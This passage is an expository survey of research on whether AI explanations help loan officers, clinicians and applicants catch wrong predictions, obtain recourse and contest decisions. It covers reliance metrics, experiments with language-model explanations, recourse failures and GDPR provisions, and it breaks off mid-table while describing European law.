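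## Do explanations help people catch wrong predictions?

Suppose the bank's loan officers see the opaque model's advice on each application and can overrule it. Even a true explanation of that advice improves their oversight only if it helps them follow good advice and reject bad advice. In many experiments, explanations have instead made people more likely to follow advice whether it was good or bad, or have made no difference.

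### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as a person's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

To measure these, researchers can ask participants for an answer, show them the model's advice, and then ask for a final answer. A randomly chosen group also sees an explanation. Researchers need the first answer because someone who already agreed with the model may not have relied on it. The table shows how they would score a loan officer who at first disagrees with the model about an applicant who would repay.

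| First answer | Model's advice | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Lend (right) | Lend | Correct reliance on the model |
| Refuse | Lend (right) | Refuse | Under-reliance |
| Lend | Refuse (wrong) | Refuse | Over-reliance |
| Lend | Refuse (wrong) | Lend | Correct self-reliance |

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures of how much advice changes people's answers. The switch fraction is how often people replace their first answer with the model's. The weight of advice, used for numerical estimates, is how far they move towards the model's estimate, as a fraction of the gap between it and their own. If a loan officer puts the chance of repayment at 40 per cent, the model puts it at 80 and the officer settles on 50, the weight is 0.25. Neither measure shows whether the person was right to change their answer.

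Overall accuracy can mislead too. Suppose the model is right about 80 applications in 100. Without explanations, officers follow 60 of the 80 correct recommendations and overrule 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so they get 68 decisions right. With explanations, they follow 72 and overrule 5, so they get 77 right, which is still fewer than the 80 they would get by accepting every recommendation. The bank could truthfully report that explanations improved its decisions, although its officers now catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

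Jessica Hullman objects that scoring by outcome can penalise sensible behaviour. If a loan officer correctly judges that the model is more likely to be right than they are and follows its prediction, most researchers would still record over-reliance if the applicant defaulted. The score doesn't distinguish misjudging how likely the model is to be right from making a poor choice given that judgement. This matters most in lending and other fields where even the best prediction is often wrong, and less when researchers compare groups who saw the same cases, because bad luck affects both groups equally.

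### Experiments with conventional models

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether simple, visible models would help by asking people to estimate apartment prices with a model's assistance. Participants who could see the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at deciding when to follow it and worse at noticing its large mistakes. These results challenge the case for interpretable models, though Rudin could reply that the case depends more on experts who examine a model at length than on members of the public making quick estimates.

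Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied whether people and AI make better decisions together than either does alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Participants judged the sentiment of texts and answered logic questions. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) reports that the teams achieved this with explanations, but also when people saw only the AI's advice and how confident it was. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, even when it was wrong.

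Doctors have not done much better. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested several hundred clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states. Each saw nine written cases, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with image-based explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from deliberately biased models. Explanations did not mitigate that harm, according to pslhub's summary of the study (2023). They exposed the fault by highlighting irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but the clinicians still followed the model (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

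In other medical experiments, AI advice helped and explanations added little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time without AI, 87.7 per cent with its predictions and 88.5 per cent when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested three displays on 121 participants: figures on the AI's performance, how much each feature contributed to the prediction, and similar cases. Participants identified 10 per cent of the ill patients when they used a standard clinical rule and 60 to 62 per cent when they used AI, whichever display they saw.

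### Explanations from language models

A language model can explain its advice in fluent prose, which is easier to read than a chart of each feature's share of a prediction and may be more persuasive. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Si and colleagues in which people who received explanations from ChatGPT became less accurate on the questions it got wrong.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking price was reasonable in 16 listings with photographs and specifications. Three car experts had already decided the right answers. GPT-5.1 gave advice, with or without a short written explanation, and the researchers chose the listings so that its advice was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants saw the advice from the start, so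 the experiment measured how often they agreed with it rather than how often they changed their minds.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overruled wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Correct overall | 62.4% | 65.4% |

The explanations increased overall accuracy by about three percentage points because participants followed more of the correct advice. They didn't help participants find errors, and the small fall in the second row could be due to chance. Participants in both groups would have scored 75 per cent by accepting all the advice.

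Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two more verdicts from GPT-5.1, one from the photographs alone and one from the specifications alone. This made participants follow right advice more often (74.7 per cent, up from 69.8) and overrule wrong advice less often (35.8 per cent, down from 41.9). They followed the advice more when the two verdicts agreed, but they weren't more careful when the verdicts conflicted. The researchers had designed the study so that the advice was just as likely to be right whether or not the verdicts agreed. Hullman's objection applies here, because participants couldn't have known this. Agreement between two sources is usually a good sign, so it was not foolish to trust it.

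The most encouraging recent result comes from medicine. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real patients from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

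Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures only weakly support this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning adopted its diagnosis about 30 per cent of the time. Those who saw only the diagnosis adopted it 25 to 31 per cent of the time. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also produced slightly better advice, with 16 correct diagnoses instead of 15. The advantage of showing the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was not significant among the cases where GPT-4 performed the same in every format. That comparison left out some of the cases where advice mattered most, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

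Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses were the most likely to repeat GPT-4's mistakes. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they chose it between 63 and 80 per cent of the time. This happened even though doctors often reason with such lists, and seeing alternatives might be expected to make them doubt the first one.

### Results across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of the earlier research, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference to either comparison.

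Whether the people or the AI were better at the task made a large difference to how well they did together. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. For classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73, and the two together 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A loan officer who predicts repayment worse than the model may therefore be a poor judge of when to overrule it, with or without an explanation.

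Two publications from autumn 2026 complicate this picture. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. The general pattern was the same, but people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. However, the gain is measured against people working alone, so it would also grow if explanations only persuaded people to follow an AI that was better than they were. The finding is exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from those without in other ways.

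In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2024 collection and checked whether participants were told the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This may be because people need to see many explanations alongside the correct answers before they can recognise a bad explanation.

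No experiment in the collection varied feedback at random, so something else could account for the pattern. If feedback does explain it, the benefit would be hard to get in lending, because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid.

### When an answer is cheap to check

Fok argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets someone verify the answer, and that most explanations don't do that. This is the leading account of why explanations so often fail.

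For example, suppose an AI predicts that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, you would have to solve the maze yourself to check the prediction, or else simply trust or ignore it. If the AI also highlights a path, you can check the prediction in a few seconds by following the path. Computer science has many problems like this, where a solution is slow to find but quick to check.

This is how a weaker AI can help a stronger person. Suppose 100 mazes all have exits, the AI finds a correct path through 70, and a person working alone would solve 80. The person checks the AI's paths, accepts the 70 good ones and works on the other 30. If they solve 80 per cent of those, the total is 94, more than either would solve alone. The advantage shrinks if the AI fails on the same mazes people find hard. A bad path also doesn't prove that a maze has no exit, so checking is quick only when the path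 is good.

Fok lists 29 tasks from published experiments. The explanation let people check the AI's answer in five of them: the maze task and four kinds of question answering, including trivia. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. In the other 24, which include lending, bail and fraud detection, the explanation didn't let people check the answer, and no experiment clearly showed that it made people and the AI together do better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok sorted the explanations into the two groups after the results were public. A better test would use sorters who don't know the results.

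The account fits the loan officer's problem well. An income share of −0.25 doesn't show whether the applicant will repay, and no other explanation could, because repayment is in the future. But if an explanation correctly identifies the debt ratio as the deciding feature, an officer who knows that the applicant's car loan ends next month has a good reason to overrule the model. Fok accepts that an explanation may sometimes expose an obvious fault like this. Jabbour's clinicians had the chance to spot such a fault and missed it, so the fault probably has to be obvious to the person reading the explanation.

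Fok also thinks that fidelity is largely irrelevant to making good decisions with AI advice. This is true of mazes, because a path that reaches the exit is a solution however the AI found it, but not of the car loan. If the explanation gave the applicant's debts as the reason when the model had relied on something else, the officer would check the wrong figure and might approve or refuse the loan for a bad reason.

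If the problem is that checking takes too much effort, designers can make it easier, for instance by linking each claim in an explanation to the document that supports it. They can also make accepting the model's advice take more effort, which researchers call cognitive forcing. A bank might hide the advice until the officer has recorded a decision. Mishra and colleagues report that such methods reduce over-reliance but demand more effort from people. They also cite an experiment in which contradictions within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. That result supports Fok's account, since a contradiction is one of the few faults a reader can find without knowing the right answer.

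### Trust in an unfavourable ruling

Explanations also affect the people a decision is about, who may decide not to challenge it. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, gives the results on seven-point scales.

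| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

In the study, explanations increased trust by making the process seem fair. People's feeling that the court respected them was the strongest factor, accounting for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust.

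Fewer appeals can be a good thing. An appeal costs money and causes months of worry, and someone whose case was decided correctly is better off understanding why they lost. Being treated with respect also has value in itself, even to people who lose. But the figures are averages over everyone who imagined losing, so they don't show whether the explanations discouraged the right people. Suppose 100 people lose, the court is wrong about 20 of them, and half of each group would appeal. If an explanation lowers the rate to 30 per cent for everyone, hopeless appeals fall from 40 to 24, but justified appeals also fall from 10 to 6, so four more people live with a wrong ruling. An explanation that helped people judge their own cases would reduce the hopeless appeals and increase the justified ones.

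The explanations seem to have mostly reassured people. Explaining how the AI worked in general lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as explaining the recommendation itself, which lowered it by 0.93. Yet a general explanation could help someone tell whether the court had made a mistake in their case only if the whole system had a flaw they could recognise, as Robodebt's did.

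Participants were imagining a case, and real litigants have more to lose and often have lawyers. Still, something similar happens in real courts without AI. In *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background*, a study of 189 defendants in Dutch criminal cases, those who felt the hearing had treated them fairly had more trust in judges and less intention to protest against the outcome. In an online experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer and colleagues found that receiving a favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of trust in AI systems that allocate resources. A losing party is therefore unusually suspicious to begin with, and some of that suspicion is useful, because appeals are one of the ways courts find out that their software is faulty. Similarly, a bank whose explanations are so courteous that nobody complains to the ombudsman loses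 one way of finding faults in its software.

### Professionals at work

Loan officers differ from most participants in these experiments. Mishra and colleagues paid people £2.50 for a session that typically took 17 minutes, whereas a loan officer has years of practice, a caseload, and a manager who may ask why a loan went bad. An officer might examine explanations more carefully because mistakes have consequences, or might follow the model because nobody is blamed for agreeing with it.

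Errors are also far more common in experiments than a bank would tolerate. The AI was wrong in a fifth to a quarter of cases in most conditions of the car and radiology experiments. If a bank's model made an obvious mistake in one application out of 200, an officer would read 199 explanations without finding one and would probably stop reading them closely. A clinical researcher who commented on Hullman's post had not yet met an acute care clinician who found SHAP values useful under time pressure, and said that people tend to abandon such tools after a month or two. This is one person's experience, but a single-session experiment could not have detected such a decline in use.

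Experiments may underestimate how much explanations help professionals, because researchers usually give participants the same facts as the model. An explanation is most useful to someone who knows something the model doesn't, such as an officer who has spoken to the applicant and knows about the car loan. Recruiting professionals doesn't fix this by itself, since the clinicians and radiologists in the experiments worked from written cases and never met the patients. The Swedish mammography trial did follow radiologists at work, but it wasn't designed to separate the effect of explanations from that of the AI's advice.

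A bank could run the missing experiment by giving explanations to a random half of its officers for a year, including some applications where the model's advice is known to be wrong, and comparing how many of those errors each half caught. It would also need to count the good recommendations each half overruled, since officers who rejected every recommendation would catch every error.

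## Can explanations help people contest or change a decision?

An applicant who is refused a loan can use an explanation to accept the refusal, pay off some debts and apply again, which is recourse, or to argue that the bank should have lent in the first place, which is contestability. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that people who seek recourse assume the model is sound and the bank is trying to help, whereas people who contest a decision suspect an error that the bank may prefer they don't find.

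Contesting a decision and changing it also require different information. Advice on how to get a better decision has to concern things people can change, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't, such as race or age. A single counterfactual explanation will therefore rarely serve both purposes.

### Advice that leads nowhere

Advice to change a feature works only if the applicant can change it and the change alters the decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) lists every value a person could change a feature to and scores the feature by the share of those values that would lead to approval. In one example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve them with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1, and age scores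 0 because nobody can change it.

American lenders often choose the reasons in their refusal letters by taking the features with the largest SHAP or LIME scores. Cheon and colleagues tested this on three public credit datasets, with up to four features in each letter. On a version of FICO's credit data, a logistic regression refused 56 per cent of applicants. Of those, 41 per cent could have got the loan by changing one feature, 37 per cent only by changing several together, and 22 per cent not by any change. SHAP listed no feature that would have been enough by itself for 77 per cent of the refused applicants, and LIME listed none for 93 per cent. Any method would have failed for at least 59 per cent, because they had no such feature. On German credit data, 74 per cent of the refused applicants had one, but SHAP's lists never included it.

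People who know which feature could change a decision can still be misled if they don't know how far to change it, or in which direction. One applicant was using 99 per cent of their available credit. A boosted-tree model would have approved them at 66 per cent but not at 55. Another earned 4,100 a month and could have got the loan only by earning at least 581 less. In a linear model, a feature's effect can't change direction like this, which is a point in favour of readable models. But readability did not help the 22 per cent whom the logistic regression would have refused whatever they did.

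These estimates are optimistic because they assume people can make any change that isn't physically or logically impossible. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) notes that a change one person can make may be impossible for another, and that someone may be able to make either of two changes but not both. It also quotes Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's worry that disadvantaged people probably need recourse most often and have the least time and money to act on it.

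Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people who can't change the result, and alerting developers or regulators instead. That would save applicants wasted effort, but it would also deny explanations to some of the people with the strongest grounds for complaint. In another of their examples, the most accurate model refuses everyone aged 60 or over. Of the 40 older people with large savings, 10 repaid their loans, and nothing they could have changed would have led the model to approve them. They need to know that they were refused because of their age so that they can contest the decision.

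### Advice that stops working

A change that would secure approval today may not do so next year. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses a model to pick candidates for a programming job. The model has learned that good candidates tend to have either a master's degree in software engineering or a busy record on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Studying for the degree makes people better programmers, but a busy record is only a sign of skill, and anyone can fake one with software that posts something every day. If the company advises rejected candidates to be more active on GitHub and many of them cheat, the record will stop predicting skill, and the next version of the model will give it no weight.

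The same could happen at the bank. Suppose 100 past borrowers had a savings account and 80 of them repaid, because careful people tend to open such accounts. The bank advises refused applicants to open one, and 300 do. An account doesn't make anyone careful, so only 90 of these 300 repay their loans. Among all account holders, 170 out of 400 have repaid, or 42.5 per cent, which is below the bank's threshold. Once the bank refits its model, it may refuse people who have just followed its advice, along with careful people who opened accounts without being advised to.

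König and colleagues compared three kinds of advice in simulations, including one based on real college records. Counterfactual explanations recommend changes that would alter the model's output. Causal recourse does the same, but accounts for how changing one feature affects others. Improvement-focused recourse recommends changes that would make the person qualified. In the college simulation, refitting the model reduced the acceptance rate by nearly 80 per cent among people who had followed the first two kinds of advice, but did not change it among those who had followed improvement-focused advice. The simulations made superficial changes easier than real ones, so the first two methods always recommended superficial changes. A bank whose counterfactual explanations mostly recommend paying off debts might see a much smaller fall.

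Improvement-focused advice resembles the causal explanations that Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe people, and it has the same drawback: the bank must first find out what makes people repay. The advice can also fail, because if the weakest applicants all get degrees, the average graduate becomes less able and a refitted model may reject graduates too. A bank could protect applicants by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period. It would then bear the cost of advice that doesn't make people safer borrowers, and so would have a reason to give better advice.

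### When one true reason is not enough

Advice can also fail because it is incomplete. Many organisations decide by fixed rules, any one of which can be enough for a refusal, and they increasingly use language models to write the explanations. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. They have more than 100,000 dollars in assets and own a home they could live in, either of which rules them out. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, explained only that their assets were over the limit. This was true, but if they reduced their assets and applied again, they would be refused again because of the house.

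Whether one reason is enough depends on how the rules overlap. Suppose an applicant has a debt ratio of 45 per cent, missed a payment last year, started a new job last month and has no guarantor. The bank might use either of these sets of rules.

| | Separate rules | Overlapping rules |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if | Debt ratio above 40% | Debt ratio above 40% and no guarantor |
| Refuse if | Missed payment in the past year | Missed payment in the past year and no guarantor |
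| Refuse if | Less than six months in the job | Less than six months in the job and no guarantor |
| Smallest change that gets the loan | Put all three right | Find a guarantor |

If the three rules are separate, an applicant who fixes the one or two problems given in the letter is still refused under at least one other rule. If the rules overlap, any complete reason includes the missing guarantor, and once the applicant finds one, none of the three rules applies. In general, an explanation can lead to approval only if it includes at least one changeable fact from every set of facts that is enough for refusal.

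Arunkumar turned seven real sets of rules into programs and checked every possible combination of facts. The results below cover refusals with two or more sufficient reasons.

| What the rules decide | No single reason is enough to act on | Unchangeable facts alone cause the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Access to cloud documents | 95% | 15% |
| Access to code repositories | 0% | 0% |
| Where software may come from | 100% | 0% |
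| Special privileges for software | 100% | 0% |
| Food assistance | 95% | 45% |
| Federal student aid | 99.8% | 70% |
| Public housing | 100% | 86% |

The rules for code repositories are the exception because their reasons share a fact, like the guarantor in the loan example. Every combination of facts counts equally in the percentages, so they do not show how often real applicants face this problem.

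Arunkumar then had 20 language models explain 210 refusals, almost all of which had several reasons, and checked whether any change to the facts each explanation cited would have reversed the decision. Such a change existed for 23 to 70 per cent of explanations from the 11 smallest open models, 44 to 97 per cent from four larger ones, and 92 to 99 per cent from five leading commercial models. These shares fell as the number of reasons grew. The middle row below covers four open models that reasoned at length before answering.

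| Models | Two reasons | Three reasons | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 59% | 33% | 12% |
| Open models with extended reasoning | 97% | 92% | 76% |
| Leading commercial models | 99% | 98% | 84% |

Checking whether the explanations gave true reasons was no better than tossing a coin for identifying these failures. Arunkumar asked three language models to judge whether the reasons were correct, and they gave high marks to 84 to 89 per cent of explanations. When GPT-6 Luna instead judged whether acting on an explanation would succeed, it could tell working explanations from failing ones almost perfectly.

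Asking the explaining models to name every rule raised the scores of all 14 open models that had scored below 90 per cent, by 14 to 61 percentage points. But the scoring is lenient, because an explanation counts as a success if it cites enough facts, whether or not it proposes a change that works. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the applicant, only 8 to 56 per cent of their explanations gave advice that would have led to approval if followed exactly.

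All seven sets of rules were completely readable, so even a bank with an interpretable model can mislead people by giving only one reason. It would do better to compute all the reasons from its rules and check each letter against those reasons.

### What makes a decision wrong

If the bank should have approved the loan, even good advice leaves the applicant to make up for the bank's mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out what the applicant would have to show to contest the refusal. They judge decisions by the decision-maker's own aims. If a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, its decision is normatively correct when it lends to someone who would repay or refuses someone who wouldn't.

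Nobody can know beforehand whether an applicant will repay, so banks rely on probabilities. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows from the bank's threshold and the true probability of repayment for people with the applicant's features. The bank's actual decision depends on its model's estimate of that probability and on the features in its records, and either may be wrong.

The bank's original formula put the refused applicant's probability of repaying at 0.38. Suppose 45 per cent of people with the same income and debts would repay. The estimate is too low, but the refusal is epistemically correct, because 0.45 is still below the threshold of 0.5. It is normatively incorrect for the 45 in every 100 who would have repaid. If the true figure is 55 per cent, the refusal is epistemically incorrect for everyone with that income and those debts.

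Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability, with the strongest at the top of the table. Anchors, described earlier, are rules that cover a set of similar cases with the same output.

| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges what this applicant would do | Relevant facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not what this applicant's true features warrant | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
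| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about this applicant or someone similar | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for this applicant or someone similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

### Explanations that offend common sense

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that people can contest decisions by comparing explanations with their intuitions. For example, an applicant who learns that asking for a bigger loan would have improved their chances can object that this makes no sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found such a case in a model they fitted to German credit data. The model rejected an applicant it would have approved for a loan about 3 per cent larger.

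The result is absurd, but it doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong. If the larger loan is no safer, the model must be wrong about one of the two requests, and the mistake may be approving the larger one.

An artificial example shows that LIME and anchors have the same weakness. Each applicant has one feature, *x*, which equals their true probability of repaying, so a bank with a threshold of 0.5 should lend to everyone whose *x* is above 0.5. Its model estimates the probability as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2*x* otherwise. The bank therefore lends to people whose *x* is between 0.25 and 0.75.

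| Explanation | Applicant's *x* | Decision | What looks wrong | Is the decision correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.20 | Refuse | The model would approve a very similar person at 0.26 | Yes, and the other person should be refused too |
| LIME | 0.60 | Lend | A higher *x* lowers the estimate | Yes |
| Anchor | 0.55 | Lend | The rule "lend between 0.25 and 0.75" covers people below 0.5 | Yes |

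In each row, the intuition is sound and the model makes errors on similar applicants, but it is right about the applicant in question. An explanation that conflicts with common sense is therefore not enough by itself to show that a decision is wrong.

An explanation can still be useful evidence. In two of the three rows, the applicant got the loan and had nothing to contest. In the German data, the absurd counterfactual was a good warning sign, because it came from a decision tree that the researchers had allowed to grow without limit. That tree classified 68 per cent of applicants correctly and refused 26 per cent of the good ones. A tree limited to three levels classified 73 per cent correctly and refused only 7 per cent of the good ones.

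How much evidence an applicant needs depends on what they are asking for. Huang and Grote distinguish between enough evidence to reverse a decision and enough to start a review, and they call a decision contestable if the applicant has enough for a review. By that standard, the odd result about loan size should be enough to start a review. Selbst and Barocas's argument therefore supports reviews much more strongly than reversals.

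Counterfactuals can also give someone grounds to contest a decision by revealing that it depended on something the deployer is not allowed to consider. Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside, but Huang and Grote imagine an employer who rejects Kenji and explains that he would have got the job with another year of experience. It may also be true that he would have got it if he were white. If so, he can contest the decision on that ground, regardless of whether the change in race or the change in experience was smaller.

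But the employer chooses which counterfactual to give. Checking one forbidden feature at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a black man, but accept her if she were a white man. With five forbidden features, there are 31 combinations to check.

A person contesting a decision may also need evidence besides a counterfactual. Kyle Behm might have learned from a counterfactual that a better result on the personality test would have got him an interview, but he would still have had to show that his bipolar disorder lowered his score and did not affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to show that it did not affect his work, but another applicant with the same score might have had none.

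### Evidence that can reverse a decision

The simplest ground for reversing a decision is an error in the bank's records. Suppose the records put the applicant's debt ratio at 25 per cent when it is really 19. With the correct figure, the original formula gives a score of 0.5 + 1.5 − 1.9 = 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.52, so the bank should lend. It can't easily refuse without casting doubt on its own model.

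Applicants may not know about such errors, for example if the bank has picked up the court record of someone with the same name. A counterfactual reveals the error only if it mentions the incorrect information, so Huang and Grote recommend asking applicants to confirm their records. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let people run the model on a limited number of altered applications. Huang and Grote propose something similar, with caseworkers suggesting which changes to test. They accept that the number of tests has to be limited, because an outsider who ran enough of them could reconstruct the model or work out private facts about other people.

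A different ground is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Building a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the fitting process, and each choice can produce a slightly different model. Suppose the bank repeats the process 100 times, and 60 of the models refuse the applicant while 40 approve. If refusal is correct, 40 models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 60 are. A model picked at random is therefore wrong about this applicant with a probability of at least 40 per cent. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general rule:

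probability of an epistemically incorrect decision ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

They want banks to report this split to each applicant, using models chosen without regard to that applicant's details.

This ground for appeal is weaker than it looks. The 40 per cent describes the bank's way of choosing a model, not this refusal, which is correct if the 60 models are right. Models will also tend to disagree about people close to the threshold, wherever the bank sets it. Applicants who are approved rarely appeal, so reversing every refusal on which the models disagree would in effect lower the threshold. The argument is more persuasive when the models' estimates are far apart, say 0.2 and 0.8, because the bank then has little idea how risky the applicant is.

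Sometimes the data and the model are both right, but the person affected knows something that the model leaves out. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. A student accused of cheating might produce early drafts of an essay, and the refused applicant might show that their car loan ends next month. Freiesleben and colleagues base this ground for contesting a decision on the principle that people should use all the evidence they have. They prove that the best possible model with extra features makes no more wrong decisions on average than the best possible model without them.

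The proof assumes that the bank sees the extra features for everyone. In an appeal, applicants choose what to submit, and they will mention a car loan that is about to end but probably not a job that is about to end. The bank also has no model of how much the new fact matters, so applicants have to argue for its importance, which favours articulate people. Overruling evidence is still the most direct way to correct a model's misjudgment of someone whose records are accurate, but the reviewer has to ask for unfavourable facts too.

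People also have to know which facts are worth submitting. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a condition that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual link doesn't apply to him. He can object only if he learns that his diet affected the prediction and knows enough medicine to see why that is a mistake. Without the explanation, he might never think to mention his condition, though the explanation doesn't prove his case.

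### Individuals, groups and auditors

An odd explanation that can't settle one applicant's case can still show an auditor that the model is faulty. Suppose an auditor reruns 1,000 refused applications with slightly larger loan requests, and the model approves 80 of them. If asking for more never makes a borrower safer, the model must be wrong about the original request, the larger one, or both in each of those 80 cases. An applicant needs to know which decision is wrong, but the auditor doesn't, because either error is a reason to fix the model. Auditors can also check all 31 combinations of forbidden features, which would quickly use up an applicant's limited number of tests. Selbst and Barocas's method therefore seems better suited to people who examine many decisions than to people who contest one.

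Huang and Grote likewise leave it to experts to establish whether a model is reliable, since ordinary people can't be expected to have the necessary training. The public is entitled to assurance that the experts have done so. Journalists and campaigners can help provide this assurance, but they are limited by what they can find out. Campaigners could publicise Robodebt's method because they knew it, whereas ProPublica had to infer how COMPAS worked from its scores.

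Groups are also better placed to object to the bank's standards. A threshold affects everyone who applies, and a consumer group or regulator can compare its effects across all of them. Freiesleben and colleagues hold the bank to its own aims and threshold, so an applicant can't use their framework to argue that the threshold is too high. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes a related criticism of recourse, that it usually begins only after the system has fixed the outcome people should aim for.

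But a finding about the whole model doesn't settle individual cases. A model might approve the same share of applicants from every ethnic group and still have rejected Kenji because of his race. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) treats opacity as one of five barriers to contesting a decision. Besides an explanation, people need access to evidence, somewhere to take their case, clear standards and an effective remedy. The paper counts an appeal process as a failure if nobody can meet its standards. The auditor who finds 80 faulty pairs may get the bank to fix its model, but applicants the bank has already refused will still need someone with the power to reopen their cases.

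## What the law requires and what enforcement has achieved

A refused applicant who suspects a mistake can complain to a regulator or go to court, and several laws require the bank to explain its decision. Rulings by European regulators and courts show that this duty has forced some secretive companies to disclose more, but that other duties, such as having a human review a decision, have often mattered more.

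### Three European laws

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, bans fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

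Articles 13 to 15 also require an organisation that makes such decisions to tell people so, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Under Articles 13 and 14 it must do this whether or not people ask, while Article 15 gives people the right to ask. None of these articles uses the word "explanation", which appears in recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR therefore contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions.

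The GDPR rules depend on whether a human takes part in the decision, not on whether the model is opaque. They cover a bank that automatically applies the original loan formula and threshold, but not a bank whose officers genuinely weigh the output of a neural network before deciding. Two newer laws cover decisions in which humans take part.

| Law | Decisions covered | Who must explain | What the person can get | Applies from |
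|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Fully automated decisions with significant effects | The organisation that makes the decision | Meaningful information about the logic, human intervention and a chance to contest | May 2018 |
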